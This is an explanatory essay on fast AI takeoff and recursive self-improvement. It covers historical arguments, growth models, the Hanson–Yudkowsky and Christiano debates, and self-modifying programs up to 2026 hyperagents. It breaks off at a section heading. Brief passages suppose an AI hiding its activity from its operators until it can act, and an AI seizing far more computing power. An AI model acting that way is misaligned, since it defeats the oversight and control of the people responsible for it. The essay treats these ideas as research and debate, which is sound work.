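# How a Fast AI Takeoff Could Unfold in Software, AI Research and Chip Design

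## What a fast takeoff is

A fast takeoff is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it within months or less. The word "takeoff" refers to that transition, however long it takes. People who expect a fast one usually point to a feedback loop. AI systems now do part of the work of building AI systems, so a better system could speed up the development of its successor, which could then speed up the next. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) judged in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI had not yet sped up its own development enough to cause such rapid progress, but that newer systems were probably getting close.

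Writers disagree about how short a takeoff must be to count as fast. According to the summary in *Superintelligence 6*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* called a takeoff fast if it took minutes to days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or centuries. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by the economist Cunningham (2026), reproduces a 2018 definition by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano that is based on economic growth. Under that definition, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and fast otherwise. An eight-month takeoff is therefore moderate by Bostrom's definition and fast in the sense used here, while Christiano's test could not classify it until its effects reached world output.

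### How developers make an AI model

A model such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very large collection of numbers and the code that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. The numbers start out random. In training, a computer feeds the model data (text, program code, worked problems), compares the output with the data or scores it by a rule, and adjusts the numbers slightly to make the next attempt a little better. It repeats this an enormous number of times, on thousands of specialised chips at once. Chan and colleagues note that one such run can take three months or more for the largest models. The developer then usually gives the model some shorter rounds of extra training before people run it.

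All of this takes computing power, or compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) divides compute by use. Training compute is used for the big run just described. Inference compute is used to run a finished model, including one that works as a researcher. Experimental compute is used to try out ideas, often on small models, before anyone commits months of chip time to them. A laboratory with a fixed number of chips has to divide them among the three uses.

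A developer can get a better model by improving either the hardware or the software. Chan and colleagues define hardware advances as increases in the quality or quantity of chips. Software advances cover improvements to the data, the algorithms, the code and the way a laboratory runs its research. Cunningham and colleagues measure software progress by how much training compute a new model needs to predict text as well as GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. Better algorithms cut that amount by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. They call the underlying quantity algorithmic efficiency, which is higher when a given capability needs less training compute.

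The two kinds of advance also take effect at different speeds. A laboratory can copy a software improvement onto the chips it already owns almost at once. Before it can use a better chip, a factory has to make the chip and someone has to build a data centre to hold it. Chan and colleagues look to software first for this reason and because AI is quickly getting better at software research.

### Good's argument and its missing step

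The idea that machines might run away from their makers in this manner is older than any of the technology. The British statistician Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote that a machine good enough to design a better machine would set off an "explosion". The version that everyone cites takes up three sentences of Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a paper that otherwise has a good deal to say about how brain cells might group together. In steps, it goes like this:

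1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Each better machine could design a better one still.
5. So there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind. *(This does not follow.)*

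Good left the fourth step to the reader. The philosopher Chalmers (2010) supplies it in *The Singularity*, arguing that if people built the first ultraintelligent machine, and it can design better machines than people can, then it can design one better than itself, and similar reasoning applies to the next machine. Connolly, Althaus and Skipper, in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, restore a condition that many quotations drop. Good thought the machine would be the last invention people needed to make only if it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

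The fifth step can be false even if the first four are true, because they don't determine how large each improvement is or how long it takes. Chalmers gives the example of a 10% gain in intelligence that yields only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Even if this continues forever, intelligence levels off about 21% above where it started. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, gives a similar case in which every gain is half the last and the system never exceeds double its starting level. Improvements can also stay the same size but take longer each time. If each machine is 10% better than its designer, but each design takes twice as long as the one before, starting at one year, then the first four improvements take fifteen years and produce a machine 46% better than the original. The fifth improvement takes another sixteen years.

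So the argument needs another premise, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He regards it as the argument's most crucial assumption and the most promising one for an opponent to attack. He also finds it plausible, because small differences in design ability among people seem to make huge differences to what they design. His example is Alan Turing, whose ability led to a computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important. This is weak support, because Turing worked at the start of a field, when the early discoveries had yet to be made. Chalmers's more modest point, that the thesis only has to hold for long enough and not forever, is harder to dismiss. Forty-nine successive gains of 10% would multiply an ability a hundredfold.

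Intelligence may also have no scale on which a fast takeoff makes sense. Walsh points out that exponential growth on one scale is a straight line on a logarithmic one, and Chalmers concedes that some rescaled measure will always make the argument for an intelligence explosion fail. Chalmers therefore replaces intelligence with an ability that can be used to improve itself, such as programming. We can then ask whether that ability grows and, separately, which other abilities grow with it. For example, an explosion in programming skill might or might not bring scientific skill with it.

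Walsh's favourite objection is that skill at a task differs from skill at improving how one learns. He wrote that better speech recognition had done nothing to improve the deep learning algorithms behind it. This example is less persuasive now that AI systems write much of the code for their successors. The distinction holds up better, because writing code on request and finding a better way to train are different abilities, and progress in the first does not guarantee progress in the second.

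### Three kinds of growth

Linear growth adds the same amount in every period. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor in every period, so the doubling time stays constant. In faster-than-exponential growth, the doubling time shrinks.

Chalmers takes an example of the last kind from the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, who published it in 1985. In it, human-level AIs design computer processors and double processor speed every two years of their own working time. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The AIs then run twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third six months, and the fourth three months. The total time never passes four years, however many doublings follow. The table compares this process with linear and exponential growth, with all three starting at 1 and reaching 2 after two years.

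| Years elapsed | Linear | Exponential | Faster than exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 2.75 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 16 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | no finite value |

The curve that eventually shows runaway growth is the lowest after one year, and after two years nobody could identify it from its level alone. Early data are therefore a poor guide to which kind of growth is under way.

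The word "singularity" in its mathematical sense comes from the case in the bottom right cell, and means a point at which a quantity has no finite value. As Chalmers says, physical limits would stop any real process before it reached that point, though perhaps far above human ability. Growth can also accelerate forever without reaching a singularity. In a passage that Cunningham quotes, the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones distinguish a "Type I" explosion, in which the growth rate rises without bound but output stays finite at every date, from a "Type II" explosion, in which output becomes infinite in finite time. Walsh complains that many people who predict a singularity argue only for exponential growth.

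AI progress is already roughly exponential. A 2.5-fold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency is exponential if it holds steady, and the rate would have to rise a great deal to produce a fast takeoff. Cunningham and colleagues classify the possibilities by how the growth rate changes as technology improves, with outside inputs such as human labour and training compute held fixed. If the rate falls, progress fizzles out. If it stays constant, which requires the opposing forces to balance exactly, progress is exponential. If it rises, they call this self-sustaining acceleration. Holding the outside inputs fixed matters because a laboratory that buys twice as many chips every year may well speed up without its AI being the cause. They add that the rate can rise for a while and then stop rising.

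### Three feedback loops

How fast a loop runs depends on how much the system improves with each turn and how long each turn takes (its generation time). AI now contributes to at least three loops, and their generation times differ greatly.

The shortest loop runs through program code. The AI rewrites a working program, times the new version, keeps it if it is faster and passes a test for correct results, and then starts again. Each round can take minutes. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark describe an exercise like this in which the AI speeds up a program that trains a small AI model. When the program trains or runs AI, the speedup frees chips for other work. How far the loop can go depends heavily on how inefficient the original code was.

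Research is the middle loop. Its inputs are human or AI labour, compute for experiments, and data. Researchers propose a change to the way they train models, test it on a small scale, keep it if it works, and eventually train a new model that combines many such changes. The new model then adds to the research labour. A single experiment may take hours or days, but a whole cycle takes months if it includes a full training run. Laboratories can shorten the cycle by training an existing model further instead of starting over. Chan and colleagues describe a loop in which better AI enlarges the effective research workforce, and the larger workforce builds better AI. Other technologies have had similar loops. Better chips, for example, have long powered better tools for designing chips. Chan and colleagues think AI differs in how much of the work it could take over, possibly enough that each improvement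 speeds up nearly the whole process.

The slowest loop runs through chip production. Its inputs are design work, factory equipment, electricity and money, and its output is more or better chips. Engineers design the chips with help from AI, a factory makes them, and a data centre installs them. The added compute then trains and runs the AI that helps with the next design. Each cycle takes years, and longer if it requires a new factory.

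Generation time strongly affects how fast a loop grows. A loop that gains 10% per turn doubles its output in a little over seven turns. That takes about an hour and a quarter with ten-minute turns, just under two years with three-month turns, and about twenty-two years with three-year turns. Real loops do not gain the same amount on every turn, and the quick ones may also be the first to run out of things to improve.

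The loops also speed one another up. Faster code leaves more compute for experiments, better models help design chips, and new chips relieve compute shortages in research. Chan and colleagues list four things that could slow the software side, each of which could make Good's fifth step fail: ideas that get harder to find, limited compute and data, tasks that AI cannot yet do, and processes that more workers do not shorten, such as long training runs.

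### Recursive self-improvement and intelligence explosion

Writers on this subject often use two phrases to mean different things. One is "recursive self-improvement". METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, found that everyone applies it to some kind of feedback in which what models can do affects how models improve. Some writers count any such feedback, some count only feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and others count only a process that runs without people. METR's researchers abandoned the phrase as a technical term.

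Favaro and Clark belong to the last group. Anthropic uses "recursive self-improvement" to mean an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and they write that "we are not there yet". In a later newsletter, quoted in Cunningham's survey, Clark distinguishes this "maximalist" version from a "prosaic" one in which AI companies merely become more productive at a compounding rate.

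The meaning of "intelligence explosion" has changed just as much. Good did not specify a speed. Chan and colleagues use the term for an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues reserve it for AI capabilities that go to infinity in finite time (the bottom right cell of the table) and call the less extreme case "self-sustaining acceleration".

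Two imaginary laboratories show how these definitions differ. In the first, AI replaces every researcher and builds each successor alone, but progress continues at its old pace. This is recursive self-improvement as Favaro and Clark define it, but not an intelligence explosion by either Chan and colleagues' definition or Cunningham and colleagues'. In the second, people still choose every research direction, and AI helps them make three years of progress in four months before progress slows again. This is an intelligence explosion for Chan and colleagues but not for Cunningham and colleagues, and it falls short of Favaro and Clark's recursive self-improvement.

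From here on, "recursive self-improvement" means that AI helps make better AI, which then helps more, whether the effect is weak or strong. "Intelligence explosion" means years of progress in months or less, as Chan and colleagues define it, and doesn't imply infinite progress. An explosion is "software-driven" when it comes from better algorithms, data and code while the stock of chips stays about the same. "Self-sustaining acceleration" keeps the economists' meaning. An explosion might happen without it, for instance if automation made research ten times faster in one jump and the pace then held steady.

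An intelligence explosion is defined only by its speed, while a fast takeoff must also start near human ability and end far beyond it. An explosion could begin with systems that are still less capable than humans in most respects, and improvements could run out before those systems got very far past human level.

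## The early debate over a sudden takeoff

People argued about how quickly an AI could improve itself long before anyone could measure it. The best-known exchange began in November 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky took opposite sides in a long series of blog posts. Those posts fill most of the book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" was their word for an AI improving its own abilities very fast. Yudkowsky thought this could take weeks or less, and that it could happen in one place, leaving everyone else behind. Hanson mainly disputed the second claim. No AI could then do research, so both men argued from evolution, nuclear physics and the history of tools.

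### Yudkowsky's case for a jump

Yudkowsky's post *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008) gives several reasons why progress can become abrupt. In a cascade, one improvement makes a different one possible. For example, farming led to regular trade, trade to records of debts, and those records to writing. An insight is a piece of knowledge that makes many problems easier to solve, as calculus did. In a cycle, the same step repeats, with each output becoming the next input.

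His example of a cycle is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 from layers of graphite and uranium. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that may split other atoms. Each split causes k further splits on average, and the reaction dies away if k is below one. The 57th layer brought k to 1.0006, and the neutron intensity then doubled every two minutes, whereas it would have faded with k at 0.9994.

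The same arithmetic applies to self-improvement. If each improvement leads to k more of the same size, the total from one improvement, including itself, is 1 + k + k² + …. That sum is 1/(1 − k) when k is below one, and has no limit otherwise. A second post, *Recursion, Magic* (2008), works through a compiler that speeds up programs and can run on its own code. Suppose the first pass makes it 20% faster, so that k is 0.2. It can then find more speedups in the time available, and the total gain rises to 24%, then 24.8%, but never passes 25%. EURISKO, a program from the 1980s that could rewrite its own rules, also ran out of improvements.

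Yudkowsky admitted that the reactor was a loose comparison. Neutrons do the same thing every time, but nobody can make the same improvement to the same line of code twice. For an AI, k could only be an average, and it could fall as the easy improvements ran out.

Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* (2008) uses "recursion" to mean a system improving the abilities it uses to make improvements. It compares this to reinvesting the interest on a bond instead of spending it, which turns steady growth into exponential growth. An AI would have several such loops feeding one another. Yudkowsky expected the result either to stall or to grow explosively, because a gentle rise would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. He declined to predict the speed in numbers, and one reader asked how he could then call a gentle rise unlikely. He replied that few of the possible speeds would suit people,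 so an AI would probably be either stuck or too fast to follow. A commenter answered that people do the work at first, so development has to start at a human pace. This is a good answer for the early stages, but not once AI does most of the work. Another objection, in a later comment, was that the growth rate in the reinvestment equation can take any value, so the equation itself sets no boundary between fast and slow growth.

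*Hard Takeoff* also describes an AI that improves slowly until it seizes or rents far more computing power. Even if 10,000 times the compute made it improve only ten times faster, every later improvement would also run on the bigger cluster. This scenario was more plausible in 2008 than it is today, because developers now train models on thousands of specialised chips from the start. Yudkowsky expected the sharpest acceleration when an AI could do AI theory in addition to editing code.

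His main evidence was the difference between humans and chimpanzees. By his figures, the two share 95% of their DNA, and a human brain is about three times as large as that of a typical primate our size, yet only humans build reactors. He took this as a slight hint that a few final changes to a mind can produce a huge leap in ability.

In his 2013 report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky made the central question an economic one, asking what return a mind gets from reinvesting its intelligence in becoming smarter. In *New report*, the post announcing it, he gave an argument based on brain size. A bigger brain has drawbacks, so natural selection should enlarge it only while the benefit of the extra tissue outweighs them. Our ancestors' brains kept growing, which suggests that the benefit of extra tissue was rising, presumably because the wiring had improved. But the benefit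 here is reproductive success, so, as Yudkowsky acknowledged, the argument doesn't directly show how much intelligence a larger brain adds.

### Hanson's case against a lone winner

Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool. It picks a set of tools useful for improving one another, keeps the improvements to itself, and emerges only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Tools have always helped people make better tools, and Hanson thought that bursts of mutual improvement usually end quickly. He wrote that no more than three such bursts in all of history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

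Hanson also cited the real case of Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who in 1962 proposed using computers to make people better at many kinds of thinking, including designing better computer tools. His team's demonstration in 1968 introduced the public to the mouse and showed hypertext and video conferencing. The team had a head start of years and understood the potential of its tools. But it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up, and its tools never seem to have made it radically more productive, even at improving tools. Hanson's explanation was that a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

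Hanson then listed conditions that affect how far one competitor gets ahead of the rest. The lead grows when quality depends on a few crucial choices, and shrinks when information leaks, when competitors share standards, or when they buy inputs from one another. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added another condition, how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its further work.

Yudkowsky answered the Engelbart example on the same basis. He argued that k was far below one because a computer helped with only some parts of some tasks, and a mouse could not design a better mouse. The result might have been different, he said, if each click had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point. Hanson doubted Yudkowsky's figure that computers had made office workers only 10% more productive, and asked why only changes to minds should count as recursive. Yudkowsky replied that the relevant gains are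 those that people can use to make still better tools.

He also made a point that partly supports Hanson. If a team produces only 1% of the progress it depends on, a 50% rise in its productivity speeds up that progress by just 0.5%. So a project can race ahead only if it does most of the necessary work itself, and Engelbart's group did nowhere near that much. Engelbart's case is good evidence against a takeoff driven by tools for human researchers. It is weak evidence about AI that replaces the researchers, because the number of people would no longer limit how much work one organisation could do, though the organisation might still depend on outsiders for chips, data and ideas.

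### Bostrom's ratio

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) put much of this disagreement into one expression:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled design effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort a given improvement takes. People supply the effort at first. Later the system may supply most of it, and the effort then grows as the system improves.

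The outcome depends on how recalcitrance changes in the meantime. In this illustration, effort is proportional to intelligence, and every case in the table starts with the same intelligence, improving at the same speed. One unit of time is how long the system would take to double its intelligence if it kept improving at its starting speed.

| As intelligence rises, recalcitrance… | Time to double | Time to reach 16 times the start | Kind of growth |
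|---|---|---|---|
| rises with its square | 1.5 | 127.5 | slowing |
| rises in proportion | 1 | 15 | linear |
| stays constant | 0.7 | 2.8 | exponential |
| falls in proportion | 0.5 | 0.9 | faster than exponential |

The four cases differ by only a factor of three at the first doubling, but by a factor of more than a hundred at the end. Yudkowsky and Hanson both made claims about the return on research effort. In terms of recalcitrance, Yudkowsky thought evolution had shown it to be low around the human level. Hanson thought progress would take thousands of small insights, which would make recalcitrance high for any one team, though lower for a whole economy.

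Bostrom's expression doesn't supply that return. Recalcitrance is effort divided by progress, so some choice of recalcitrance can fit any history. The expression becomes informative only when someone fixes measures of progress and effort in advance.

### Christiano's case for continuous change

By 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano was the main defender of gradual takeoff. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argued that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that changes the world nearly as much. He expected self-improvement to follow the same pattern, with AI that is mediocre at improving AI arriving before AI that is great at it. He therefore predicted a slow takeoff, which he defined as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Output now takes about 25 years to double, so even this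 "slow" takeoff would be extraordinarily fast. According to Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

The research group AI Impacts looked for times when world output had broken a general form of this rule, by doubling in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC and probably another between 10,000 and 4000 BC, though estimates of output that early are rough. No later doubling broke the rule.

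Whether a takeoff is slow by Christiano's test depends on how fast AI output grows. A comment published with *A slow takeoff might still look fast* describes AI that can replace people at any job and whose output triples every year. Total output first doubles within a year when AI goes from producing as much as people do to producing three times as much. Over the previous four years, AI output grew from almost nothing to match human output, which, together with some growth in human output, also doubled the total. The takeoff therefore narrowly counts as slow. If AI output quadruples every year instead, the first one-year doubling starts when AI produces half as much as people. Total output has then risen by only about half in four years, plus any growth in human output, so the takeoff is probably fast.

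In an exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky replied to *Takeoff speeds* line by line (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He granted that a powerful AI would have precursors, but denied that a precursor with 95% of the technology would have even 10% of the impact. An hour before Fermi's pile went critical, it was almost critical but useless as a source of power. No cryptocurrency with most of Bitcoin's ideas had a tenth of its transactions a year earlier. An AI that could hide 95% of its activity from its operators would have reason to wait, while one that could hide everything might act.

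He also expected regulation to keep moderately capable AI from affecting the economy much. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes little if approval takes months. World output might therefore stay on trend until an AI was powerful enough to get around such barriers, in which case Christiano's test would give no warning.

The two also disagreed about what the gap between chimpanzees and humans implies for AI. Christiano argued that natural selection had never favored skill at technology or science in chimpanzees, so a small change could unlock a lot of neglected ability. AI developers do try to make their systems useful, so he expected them to find such easy gains early. Alexander compares evolution to a company that designs brilliant products for years before it remembers to hire a sales department. Yudkowsky answered that human brains had not evolved to build nuclear plants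 either, yet the skills that helped people make hand axes and outwit rivals turned out to be general enough for nuclear physics. He concluded that some small changes to a mind must greatly widen what it can do, and that AI developers might stumble on one.

Alexander thought the evolutionary comparison deserved little weight, and this seems right. It shows that a leap in generality is possible, but we can't infer from one evolutionary history how often such leaps occur or whether developers would have exploited the intermediate steps. Christiano's claim that mediocre self-improvement would come before an explosion has held up better. AI already helps to write the code for its successors, and no explosion has followed yet, but we can't tell from this how long the mediocre stage will last.

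### How often technologies jump

Both sides chose their historical examples freely. Yudkowsky liked nuclear weapons and the Wright brothers, while Christiano preferred computers, ships and chess programs, which had improved steadily. AI Impacts tried to improve on this by studying nearly forty technological trends, such as the height of structures, the power of explosives and the time it took to cross the Atlantic. It included many of them because someone had suggested that they contained a jump. The researchers measured how far each new record exceeded the existing trend, in years of progress at the old rate. They counted a gain of ten years or more as a discontinuity, and a gain of more than a hundred years as a large one.

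The study found ten events that clearly produced more than a century's worth of progress at once on at least one trend, including nuclear weapons, the first transatlantic telegraph and a class of superconductors discovered in the 1980s. A large jump in AI would therefore have precedents. But the study can't be used to estimate the probability of one, because its trends were not a random sample and a jump on one measure need not matter much to the world. For example, a very long bridge can beat the length record by a century's worth of progress without changing how most people travel.

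### Chollet and Thorstad against Chalmers

Chalmers's 2010 defence of the intelligence explosion depends on his proportionality thesis, that design ability keeps pace with intelligence, and on the assumption that people can build something better than themselves. The AI researcher J. S. Hall notes that this assumption doesn't follow from being able to build an equal. A mind might be able to make another at its own level even if neither could improve indefinitely. Chalmers allowed for such obstacles but saw no reason to think that a limit lay just above human ability.

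François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, criticized the idea on different grounds in his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that intelligence works only together with a body, an environment and a culture, so a better brain alone achieves little. This objection has some force against an isolated AI, but less against one in a laboratory, which already has code to edit, experiments to run and human research to draw on. Chalmers's argument also requires only one self-improving ability, such as programming.

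Chollet's other argument is a stronger objection to a sudden takeoff. Science already improves its own tools and methods, and the number of scientists has grown exponentially, yet he judged that progress had been roughly linear. In Bostrom's terms, recalcitrance would then be growing exponentially as science advanced, which is worse for a takeoff than any row of the table. But this conclusion depends on how progress is measured. For example, the 2.5-fold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency is exponential growth if we count the compute saved, but linear if we count doublings. Chollet lacked the measure his conclusion needs, which is one that tracks how much each advance helps with the next.

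*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) formalizes the idea of an environmental bottleneck. In its model, an agent makes progress by testing hypotheses. With probability β it picks the best one available, and otherwise it picks at random. If a fraction s of the hypotheses are useful, its chance of picking a useful one is β + (1 − β)s. A test takes the same time whichever agent chooses it, so a perfect agent (β = 1) can progress at most ten times as fast as one with β = 0.1, however rare useful hypotheses are. In simulations, the perfect agent took 902 units of time to finish when tests were slow, as in physical experiments, and 9.4 in a digital setting with tests a hundred times faster.

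The ceiling results from how Luuk defines intelligence. Smarter agents in the model choose better tests but can't invent quicker ones, which real researchers often do. Luuk also accepts that the bottleneck is weaker for purely digital work, which includes much AI research. Still, the model shows why being far more intelligent doesn't automatically mean working far faster.

The philosopher David Thorstad disputed the arguments of Chalmers and Bostrom in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argued that it is an extraordinary claim that machine intelligence will undergo sustained, rapid growth, and that defenders of the claim had not given strong enough evidence. He doubted such growth because good ideas get harder to find, a process can only go as fast as its slowest essential part, and physical resources run out. He added that exponential increases in computing power have often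 brought only linear gains in performance, for example in chess.

These objections vary in strength. Physical limits matter only if they lie close to present systems. Yudkowsky had discussed the chess example in *Hard Takeoff*, where he contrasted the brute-force search of the chess computer Deep Blue with a human champion's use of the game's regularities. A better method could therefore escape the poor returns of the old one. Rising difficulty is a stronger objection, but research effort would also rise as AI improved, so progress would slow only if difficulty grew faster than effort. Thorstad's strongest objection concerns the burden of proof, since Chalmers's example of Turing can't support proportional returns over dozens of generations of machines.

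### What measurement could settle

The dispute over returns is the easiest to investigate through measurement. Researchers can estimate how much effort each doubling of algorithmic efficiency took, and whether it took more than the one before. They can also test how much research a better model gets done. Together, these measurements would show whether the feedback loop has been getting stronger or weaker, and therefore whether the rising difficulty Thorstad described has outweighed the extra effort.

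Testing Hanson's doubts about a lone winner requires other data, such as how long rivals take to match a leading system and how much of a laboratory's progress comes from outside it. Christiano's test would give a definite answer, but it may do so only after the takeoff, or never if Yudkowsky is right about the economy. The yearly growth of AI output relative to human output would be an earlier sign.

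A threshold is much harder to rule out, because we would expect progress to look smooth until we reached it. Fermi predicted that his nuclear pile would go critical between the 56th and 57th layers, using a theory of how neutrons behave and measurements taken as the pile grew. AI researchers can collect measurements, but they have no comparable theory of which abilities would let an AI take over its own development.

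## Programs that improve their own code

The shortest of the three feedback loops involves changes to program code. In its simplest self-improving form, a program edits its own code, tests each change and keeps those that raise its score. If the test measures the same skill the program uses to find good changes, each success should make the next one a little easier. Programmers have built versions of this loop since the 1970s. These versions differ mainly in how the program finds changes worth trying and which parts of the system it can't change.

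### EURISKO

Douglas Lenat started work on EURISKO in 1976, as a sequel to his Automated Mathematician. The earlier program invented mathematical concepts by altering short pieces of Lisp code, guided by a few hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb, that Lenat had written. It did not change the heuristics themselves, but EURISKO could. If a heuristic rarely applied, another could write a more general version for EURISKO to try. Each heuristic had a numerical worth, which rose when it helped produce something valuable.

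Douglas Lenat used his program Eurisko to win the 1981 national tournament of a war game in which players design fleets of spaceships, and he won again the next year under changed rules. He threw out the program's bad ideas between runs, and gave himself slightly more than half of the credit.

Lenat later worked out why progress had levelled off. A mathematical concept took only a few lines of Lisp, so a small change to the code usually gave another concept. A heuristic took many more lines, and a small change to one usually gave nonsense. Lenat dealt with this by breaking heuristics into labelled parts that the program could change separately, but much of the program's success then depended on his choice of parts. He came to think such programs needed far more knowledge of the world, and moved on to Cyc, a huge hand-built database of common sense.

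### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines*, a 2003 technical report by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, describes a program that changes itself only after proving that the change is good. The program starts with axioms describing its hardware, code and goal, and with a proof searcher that works through possible proofs. If the searcher proves that making a particular rewrite now serves the goal better than continuing to look for a different one, the program makes the rewrite. The rewrite can replace any of the program's code, including the proof searcher. Because the proof compares rewriting now with searching further, the program can't get stuck on a change that helps now but blocks a larger improvement later.

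The obstacle is that useful changes rarely come with proofs. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a new testing tool for an AI that writes code. The tool sounds helpful but may confuse the AI, depending on how the AI was trained. Proving that the tool helps would require axioms that predict how a language model behaves, and nobody knows how to write those. Better theorem provers wouldn't solve this, because they would still need the axioms. Proofs remain practical for narrower claims, such as the claim that a faster piece of code always returns the same output as the old one.

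Later designs therefore replaced proof with testing. This made the loop practical, but a program can pass a test without being any better.

### Language models that rewrite their scaffolds

A language model trained on a lot of code proposes edits that usually run and often make sense, unlike EURISKO's small changes to heuristics. In most of the new systems, the model edits its scaffold, the ordinary code that gives it tools, memory and instructions. It does not change its weights, the numbers set in training.

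Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, began with a short program called an improver. It takes a task, a first attempt at it and a scoring function, asks a language model for better attempts, and returns the one that scores highest. An improver is also code, so an improver can work on itself. Its own score, û, is the average score of the solutions it produces on a set of tasks. If L is the language model and I₀ the original improver, each round computes

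I_t = I_{t−1}(û, I_{t−1}, L)

so the latest improver rewrites itself to raise û. With GPT-4 as the model, scores on a puzzle about noisy strings of bits rose over the first few rounds. One of the rewritten improvers also beat the original on five tasks it had not met before. On a logic problem the score went from 21% to 75%, but on a problem about placing facilities it went only from 20.6% to 22.1%. With two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, the same loop made the improver worse. So the model has to be fairly good at improving code before repetition helps at all.

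The Darwin Gödel Machine applies the idea to a coding agent, meaning a language model with a scaffold that lets it read, write and run code. It repeats five steps:

1. Choose a parent from an archive, which at first holds a single simple agent. High scorers with few working offspring have the best chance, but any agent can be chosen.
2. The parent goes through the logs of its own test results and proposes a feature to add.
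3. It edits its own code to add the feature, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts ten programming tasks, and more if it does well enough.
5. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a set of tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems in Python projects, up from 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agent had rewritten its editing tool to replace a chosen piece of text instead of a whole file, and had learned to make several attempts at a task and have a model pick the best. It could not change the model's weights, the archive or the rule for choosing parents. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks.

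Zhang and colleagues also ran the search with the original agent doing all the rewriting. The gains tapered off quickly, which is good evidence that the improved agents were better at making improvements. The archive also mattered, because the line of agents that led to the winner twice got worse before getting better. But the researchers had deliberately made the first agent simple, so part of the improvement came from rediscovering what human designers already knew. The final agent was about as good as the best open-source agent built by hand.

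### The successors of 2026

Several groups have since changed how the search works. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine by Wang and colleagues judges an agent by the performance of its descendants, because the agent that codes best doesn't always produce the best descendants. In *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), Liu, Liu and colleagues let an agent study its attempts at several tasks together, or compare its attempt at a task with that of an agent from another lineage, before rewriting itself. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists scores of 56.7% for the Huxley-Gödel Machine and 78.3% for the Mendel Gödel Machine on a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks. The two used different language models, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the search.

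The Darwin Gödel Machine could not edit the human-written procedure that turns test results into instructions for the next change. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe programs, called hyperagents, that can rewrite this procedure too. On the coding benchmark Polyglot, a hyperagent's score rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, which was no clear advantage over the Darwin Gödel Machine. Hyperagents did help on tasks other than coding, where skill at the task doesn't imply skill at editing code.

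In one experiment, researchers took hyperagents that had evolved on two tasks, judging research papers and designing rewards for robots, and moved them to a third, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They froze the improvement procedure so that they could measure how well it worked. In 50 rounds it raised the typical score from zero to 0.63, while the original procedure typically left the score at zero. This is unusually direct evidence that a program can get better at improving programs, and that the skill carries over to a new task.

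Two details make the result less impressive. The original agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so some of the gain came from fixing the format. Experience also gave the hyperagents a faster start but no clear lead after 200 rounds of editing themselves. The experienced ones reached 0.64 and the inexperienced ones 0.61, a difference that could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues conclude that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement".

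### Changing the scaffold and changing the weights

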